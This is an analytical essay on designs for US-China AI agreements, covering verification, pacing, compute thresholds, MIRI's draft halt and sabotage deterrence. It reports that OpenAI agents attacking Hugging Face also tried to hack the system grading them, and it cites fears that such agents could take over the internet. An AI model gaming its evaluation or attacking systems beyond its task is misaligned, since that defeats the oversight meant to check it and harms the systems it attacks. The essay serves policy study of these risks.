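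In the 1990s American nuclear weapons laboratories worked with Chinese counterparts on arms control and ways to account for nuclear material, and the two sides gave a joint demonstration in Beijing in 1998. The exchanges collapsed after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs, which China denied. AI engineers who test verification devices together would face the same danger, especially since American companies already accuse Chinese ones of copying their models.

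Later cooperation was narrower. The two countries opened a nuclear security centre in Beijing in 2016 and helped convert Chinese-built research reactors in Ghana and Nigeria to fuel less suitable for bombs. When they renewed their 1979 science agreement in December 2024, they confined it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies. Work on AI verification would therefore probably need a separate agreement.

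China has never let American inspectors count its nuclear weapons. It has far fewer than the United States and has long relied on secrecy to protect them. It may also want to hide how many AI chips it has, because an accurate count could show Washington how well export controls were working. Britain resisted arms inspections in the 1930s partly because they would have exposed how few arms it had. But China already admits foreign inspectors to private chemical plants, so it might more readily start with inspections of commercial data centres than of those its military uses.

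## Proposed agreements, from shared standards to a halt

Besides working out what inspectors can find, negotiators must decide what a treaty should restrict. Under some proposals, the United States and China would only agree to use the same safety tests, while the strictest would stop frontier training for decades. The table lists the main proposals from least to most restrictive.

| Design | Obligation | Trigger | Who checks | How it ends |
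|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tests | Test frontier models by common methods | A planned release | Each country's own testers | Either side stops |
| Banned uses | Never use AI for listed purposes | In force from the start | Mostly intelligence services | Withdrawal |
| Warning signs and brakes | Slow or pause listed steps | Agreed indicators | Evaluators inside companies, plus checks between governments | Safeguards catch up |
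| Conditional treaty | Accept audits, and a pause if the risk is too high | A compute or risk threshold | A network of safety institutes | The risk becomes acceptable |
| Inspection agency | Declare large sites and admit inspectors | The size of a site or training run | An international agency | Withdrawal after notice |
| Joint laboratory | Leave the largest training runs to one shared laboratory | A compute threshold | The laboratory's members and inspectors | The members agree to close it |
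| MIRI's draft halt | No training above 10^24 operations | In force from the start | American and Chinese inspectors and a technical body | Strong evidence that superintelligence would be safe |

### Shared tests and banned uses

Under a testing agreement, each country would test its own frontier models before release, using methods both countries had accepted. IFP recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. A government could leave a testing agreement at any time and would lose little except access to the other country's test results.

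A testing centre that answers to its government may test a leading national company's models too leniently. The two centres could guard against this by testing the same open-weight model and comparing scores, but they could not do this with closed models. The agreement would also need a rule for models that fail, because the tests would not restrict companies that could release those models anyway.

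A ban on dangerous uses might cover AI attacks on nuclear command systems or AI help with designing pathogens. MIRI's draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), cites the international protocol that bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. That protocol covers weapons with one purpose, whereas the same AI model can be used to attack a power grid or defend one.

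The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme shows how little a ban without verification can achieve when a government wants the weapon. Unverified bans work better for uses that also frighten the user. For example, neither the United States nor China wants its own AI to start a nuclear war. If either country broke a ban on giving AI that power, the main penalty would be that the other stopped observing it.

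### Warning signs and brakes

Governments could also agree in advance on when development must slow down. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that governments choose early warning indicators. Examples include rapid growth in how much AI research AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber skills, and unusual increases in computing. If the indicators showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would slow or pause specified steps before reaching it.

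Suppose the brake applies when AI's share of a laboratory's research work rises by 20 percentage points in six months. In that time, the share at an American laboratory goes from 50% to 75%, while the share at the leading Chinese one stays at 40%. If only the American laboratory has to stop using its newest model to build the next one, Washington will complain that the treaty punishes the leader. If both have to stop, Beijing will complain that China is being held back because of American haste. Negotiators would have to agree in advance which laboratories must stop.

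Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable and to carry consequences serious enough that compliance makes strategic sense. One possible model is the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering, whose risk group she once chaired. Its members, which include the United States and China, assess one another and publish lists of countries with weak controls. Banks then treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. But the lists have mostly hurt smaller countries, and the United States and China would both be hard to shame in this way.

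Some of the warning signs have already appeared. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that AI's growing ability to build its successors had sped up progress since about the summer (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026). The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to hack the system that was grading them. If negotiators set the triggers at today's levels, the restrictions would take effect immediately, but if they set them higher, they would be guessing how much further is safe. Wagman could fairly reply that any agreed trigger is better than waiting until a model can already escape.

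### The American campaign to pace development

Wagman was writing during an American debate that employees of AI companies had helped to start. In July 2026, more than 1,300 of them signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to IFP, they asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, which is a smaller request than an immediate slowdown.

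Amodei went further in September, with a plan in three steps:

- Each frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

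Amodei distinguished pacing AI development from halting it, and argued that a delay would now be useful because current models are capable enough to study for signs of deception and other failures. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. The leaders of OpenAI and xAI also called for slowing down.

In November Amodei set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The principles include risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Under this limit, a company might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

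Amodei's plan asks China to cooperate while trying to keep it behind. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in his September essay he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres. In his November essay he praised the new hotline but again called for "holding the line on export controls". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he also backs three bills, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, in response to worries about China.

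China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan notes that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as though it were White House policy. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said Amodei accepted that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics-related AI research in Shenzhen, argued that once people say AI will determine national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

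These responses appeared in Global Times, a state-run newspaper, so they are poor evidence of what Chinese officials would accept in private. But the objection is reasonable, because a limit that preserves the American lead gives Beijing more reason to cheat. Washington has also since acted on one of Amodei's requests that hurts China, restricting remote access to chips in November. The White House has encouraged companies to accept embedded evaluators, but no American law yet requires them to slow down.

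In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to obtain a deal that binds both sides. The threat could give Beijing a reason to negotiate, but only if Beijing believes Washington will lift the restrictions in return for an agreement. Amodei's approach does not offer this trade because the chip controls would stay in place.

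American opponents of the plan fear that it would make the United States lose its lead, as Leavy (2026) argued in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. If the lead is three to seven months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up anywhere from just over a quarter of it to all of it, unless Chinese companies were also delayed. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replies that Washington has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

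Others doubt that the lead itself matters much. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the lead covers, how long it would last and how a small advantage in models would become military domination. Bauschard adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, it is not obvious that the United States would still control it.

### Treaties that wait for a threshold

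Under a conditional treaty, governments would sign now, but strict duties would take effect only when a company wanted to train a model above an agreed threshold. The delay is meant to make governments more willing to accept those duties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several such proposals and recommends audits above a compute threshold. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

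Some of the reviewed proposals add a higher threshold above which nobody may train a model at all. One sets it at 2.5 × 10^25 operations, slightly above common estimates of the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. Another uses a qualitative level of "unacceptable risk" and would keep the ban "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available". A numerical threshold is easier to check but becomes outdated as algorithms improve. A risk level avoids this problem, but American and Chinese testers would have to agree on when a model had reached it.

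*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", equipment and rules that would prevent training beyond a critical threshold. Without them, each government would have to stop its own companies from crossing the threshold, and China's safety association currently has no power to do that.

Postponing the duties makes a treaty easier to sign, because a government that doubts AGI is coming expects the strict part never to apply. It also makes the treaty harder to keep, because when a company does reach the threshold, its government may be months from a great advantage and will have more to gain from breaking its promise than when it signed. Supporters can answer that inspectors and chip registers would already be in place by then, so nobody would have to set them up during a race.

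### An international inspection agency

In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that the world might eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. Under this design, countries could keep building AI above a given size but would have to declare their sites and open them to inspectors. The agency would publish its findings, which other governments could trust more than a rival's accusation.

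A response to Amodei published by the Toda Peace Institute, a research organisation in Tokyo, argues that a coalition of democracies is too narrow a basis for this work. It calls for a body with wider legitimacy to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary, with the UN working alongside regional organisations. Countries exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting.

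The IAEA cannot punish violations itself, so it reports them to the Security Council, where the United States and China could veto any penalty against themselves. An AI agency that worked the same way would therefore be much better at enforcing rules on third countries than on the two leading developers. If one of those two broke the rules, the agency's main use would be to issue a finding that justified the other's response. That might be enough if both governments wanted the agreement to survive and needed a neutral way to settle suspicions.

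### A joint laboratory

If inspections cannot build trust between rival laboratories, governments could reserve the most dangerous work for a laboratory they own jointly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes two such proposals. A "Joint AI Safety Laboratory" would develop all models trained with more than 10^23 operations, and a "Multinational AGI Consortium" would develop all those above 10^24. Each would still need inspectors to check that nobody else was training above the limit, and a way to cut off chips to anyone who did.

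Staff from each country in a joint laboratory would see the same code and data, so it would be hard for anyone to change the project secretly. But the United States would have to share its lead with China, and everyone who worked there would learn methods they could take home. If the laboratory broke up, each member might leave with a copy of the strongest model in the world.

The United States proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities, and no country could have vetoed punishment for violations. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the authority was working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. A joint AI laboratory would raise the same question of who gives up what first.

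Scher and colleagues argue instead that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligent system with human values, and that an international body would not know either. A joint laboratory would remove the race and give researchers more time, but it could still build a system it could not control.

### MIRI's draft halt

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets its limits in numbers, which its text calls best guesses:

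- Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations is illegal.
- Further training of a model that existed before the agreement is illegal above 10^23 operations.
- Any other run above 10^22 operations needs approval in advance.
- Smaller runs need no approval.
- Every cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100 chips must be in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

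The limits on training and on clusters reinforce each other. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations. Five such clusters could do it in one year by sharing the work, so the draft counts chips that work together as one cluster, even if they are in different places. The November 2026 American rule on overseas data centres applies only to sites with at least about 47 times the computing power of these 16 chips.

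DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the limit would have blocked the training of a model that already existed when Scher and colleagues wrote. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could permit larger runs for safe purposes such as self-driving cars or medicine. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because otherwise developers would eventually be able to train dangerous models without exceeding the limit.

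The United States and China would form the initial Executive Council, where either could veto any decision. Before a training run that needs approval, inspectors from both countries would visit the site and confirm in writing that the run may start. The company would have to show the technical body all its training code and data. The technical body's director could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the council's approval. Either government could therefore stop the limits from keeping pace with rapid improvements in algorithms.

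Governments would have 120 days to find their large clusters, bring them into declared sites and submit a register. A 90-day training run could start and finish in that time, so the American and Chinese governments would probably need to watch each other's largest known sites from the first day.

If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt its AI development. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. The risk of abuse is especially serious because governments would interview researchers and monitor restricted work, possibly for decades.

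Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would be a worse threat to freedom, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. The reply is strong if superintelligence is coming soon. A government that doubts it is coming will mainly see foreign inspectors with access to its laboratories and a list of people whose research it must police.

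### How a limit would end

Once governments accept a limit, the companies it restrains will press for its removal. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most dealt only with countries that wanted to leave early.

A fixed term is the simplest rule for ending the limits. But if developers expect the limits to expire, they can stockpile chips and ideas and restart much faster than before. The parties could instead let experts decide when AI has become safe enough, though governments may disagree with the experts about which risks matter. MIRI's draft would keep its limits until conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous. It suggests tests such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus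 that the methods work for superintelligence.

Finke recommends a limit that would last for a fixed period, after which an organisation created at the start would set the conditions for relaxing it. A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Four months is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the treaty suddenly started to catch up.

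Members want a short notice period so that they can leave quickly if an outsider threatens to overtake them, but a long one so that they have warning if another member leaves. In four months, a country could assemble chips and prepare a training run to start on the day its obligations ended. The withdrawal procedure may also fail altogether. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and Finke notes that the UN still does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

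### Enforcing an agreement

The most credible punishment for cheating is to stop complying too. In the earlier example with a 10% risk of catastrophe, if one state races, the other expects −10 if it races too and −19 if it holds back, so it will carry out the threat. But both states then get the race they signed the treaty to avoid, and the punishment comes too late if the cheater is already close to a decisive result.

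A suspension clause can allow a smaller response to a violation. If China refused inspectors entry to one data centre, for example, the United States could close one of its own to Chinese inspectors and restore access when China did. International law already allows a party to suspend a treaty between two countries, in whole or in part, after a serious violation by the other. A list of agreed responses would also make it clearer that a limited response was not the start of a withdrawal.

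Economic sanctions hurt smaller countries more than they would hurt the United States or China. In April 2025 American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145% and Chinese tariffs on American goods reached 125%, but both governments cut them sharply within about a month. They could impose such costs again, but each would know how quickly the other might back down. A forbidden training run may also finish before sanctions work.

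Cutting off chip sales cannot stop a training run that has already begun, and ending access to rented chips works only if the party breaking the agreement does not control the data centres. China could respond to an American violation by withholding rare earths, which would slow production of new equipment but would not stop a model already in training.

Future chips might allow a faster response. Finke describes proposals in which the parties hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure. A chip would need regular permission from both governments to keep working, so either could stop a forbidden run by withholding its key. But in a dispute over Taiwan, either government could also threaten to turn off the other country's banks and hospitals. Finke assumes no such system exists. Without one, the great powers would have few material reasons to comply and would do so mostly to protect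 their reputations.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States can also try to stop a rival without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. They might corrupt a training run in secret, attack a data centre's power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the building. Since each state expects sabotage, none should make such a bid. The paper argues that the great powers are already in roughly this position.

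Under mutual assured destruction, which the name recalls, a nuclear power can wait until it is attacked and then retaliate, but a state relying on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds. It must therefore know how close the rival is. Spies and satellites can find the largest data centres, but a training run meant to produce superintelligence may look just like one for the next commercial model. The decisive work could also move to smaller sites as algorithms improve.

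Secret sabotage is hard to attribute, which makes it safer to carry out but less useful as a warning. Engineers who find corrupted data may blame a software fault and start again, without learning that they crossed another country's red line. They could also mistake a real fault for an attack. Claiming responsibility would make the warning clear, but it would also put pressure on the victim's leaders to retaliate.

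Escalation is the most dangerous problem, because both countries have nuclear weapons and many of their data centres are near cities. Destroying a data centre would also leave intact any copies of the model's weights stored elsewhere. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium. Computer scientists whose laboratory was bombed could likewise continue at smaller, better-hidden sites, with more government support.

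Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states explain their escalation ladders, allow some transparency and build AI data centres away from cities. Sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't always work, because a government that fears losing an expensive project may be more willing to negotiate a limit. MIRI's draft treaty uses a similar idea. It would gather chips in declared sites, making it easier for others to disable them if a member broke the rules. Known sites and an agreed definition of a violation would help with visibility and attribution, but would not make an attack on a nuclear power safe.

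### The beliefs each design needs

Many disagreements about these designs come from different beliefs about AI and about the other government.

| Design | What Washington would have to believe | What Beijing would have to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tests | Chinese testers will report honestly | Test results will not lead to sanctions |
| Banned uses | The banned uses offer little military advantage | The same |
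| Warning signs and brakes | Danger will show itself in time, and China will brake too | Braking will not fix China in second place |
| Conditional treaty | China will keep its promise even when AGI is close | The United States will do so too |
| Inspection agency | Inspectors will not leak American methods | Declaring chips will not help American export controls or attackers |
| Joint laboratory | Sharing the lead is safer than keeping it | China will have equal access to the results |
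| Draft halt | Even the winner of a race would probably lose control | The same, and the American halt is real |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Superintelligence would be decisive, and China would back down before a war | The same about the United States |

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate a halt. In the earlier example, that risk makes both states prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, but each must still be at least 69% sure that the other will hold back. Even governments convinced of the danger would therefore need inspections to provide much of that assurance.

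Scher and colleagues also wrote that neither government was worried enough as of mid-2025. Since then, Xi has demanded human control and Trump has endorsed some guardrails, but neither leader has said that winning would be too dangerous. Smith (2026) argues in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that safety advocates must make China "properly scared". Warnings from an American company that also wants to keep Chinese developers behind may have the opposite effect.

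### Would it take a disaster?

Crises have sometimes persuaded rivals to agree quickly. The Cuban missile crisis led to the Moscow hotline within a year. Five months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to warn others about accidents that could spread radiation across borders. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) similarly starts a scenario for an AI slowdown after a "warning shot", an incident serious enough to change leaders' minds.

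The events of 2026 give this view some support. Amodei named the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons for wanting to slow down, and the two governments agreed on an incident channel two weeks after the September essay. By early October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll that josefely cites. The attack was a mild incident, and a much worse one might lead to a stronger agreement than an incident channel.

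A disaster might also make agreement harder. Chinese commentators blamed the Hugging Face attack on weak American regulation or used it to argue for open models. A larger incident could look like an attack, or convince each government that it needs stronger AI to defend itself. The type of disaster matters too. If a terrorist used AI to make a pathogen, governments would have a reason to restrict access to models, but not necessarily to stop training them.

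The main argument against waiting is that the first severe incident may be irreversible. Amodei feared in September that a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can reliably predict when training will produce a dangerous capability. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control every copy as well as stop new training, and by then more chips will be in unknown places.

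Governments can prepare an agreement before they are ready to accept it. The Chernobyl convention moved quickly partly because the IAEA had published guidelines on reporting such accidents the year before. Scher and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political support grows. The Center for American Progress urged the two governments to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development in September, even though it did not expect a treaty. Some of this work would be slow even after a disaster had persuaded governments to act. MIRI's draft allows 120 days just to compile the first registers of where chips are located.
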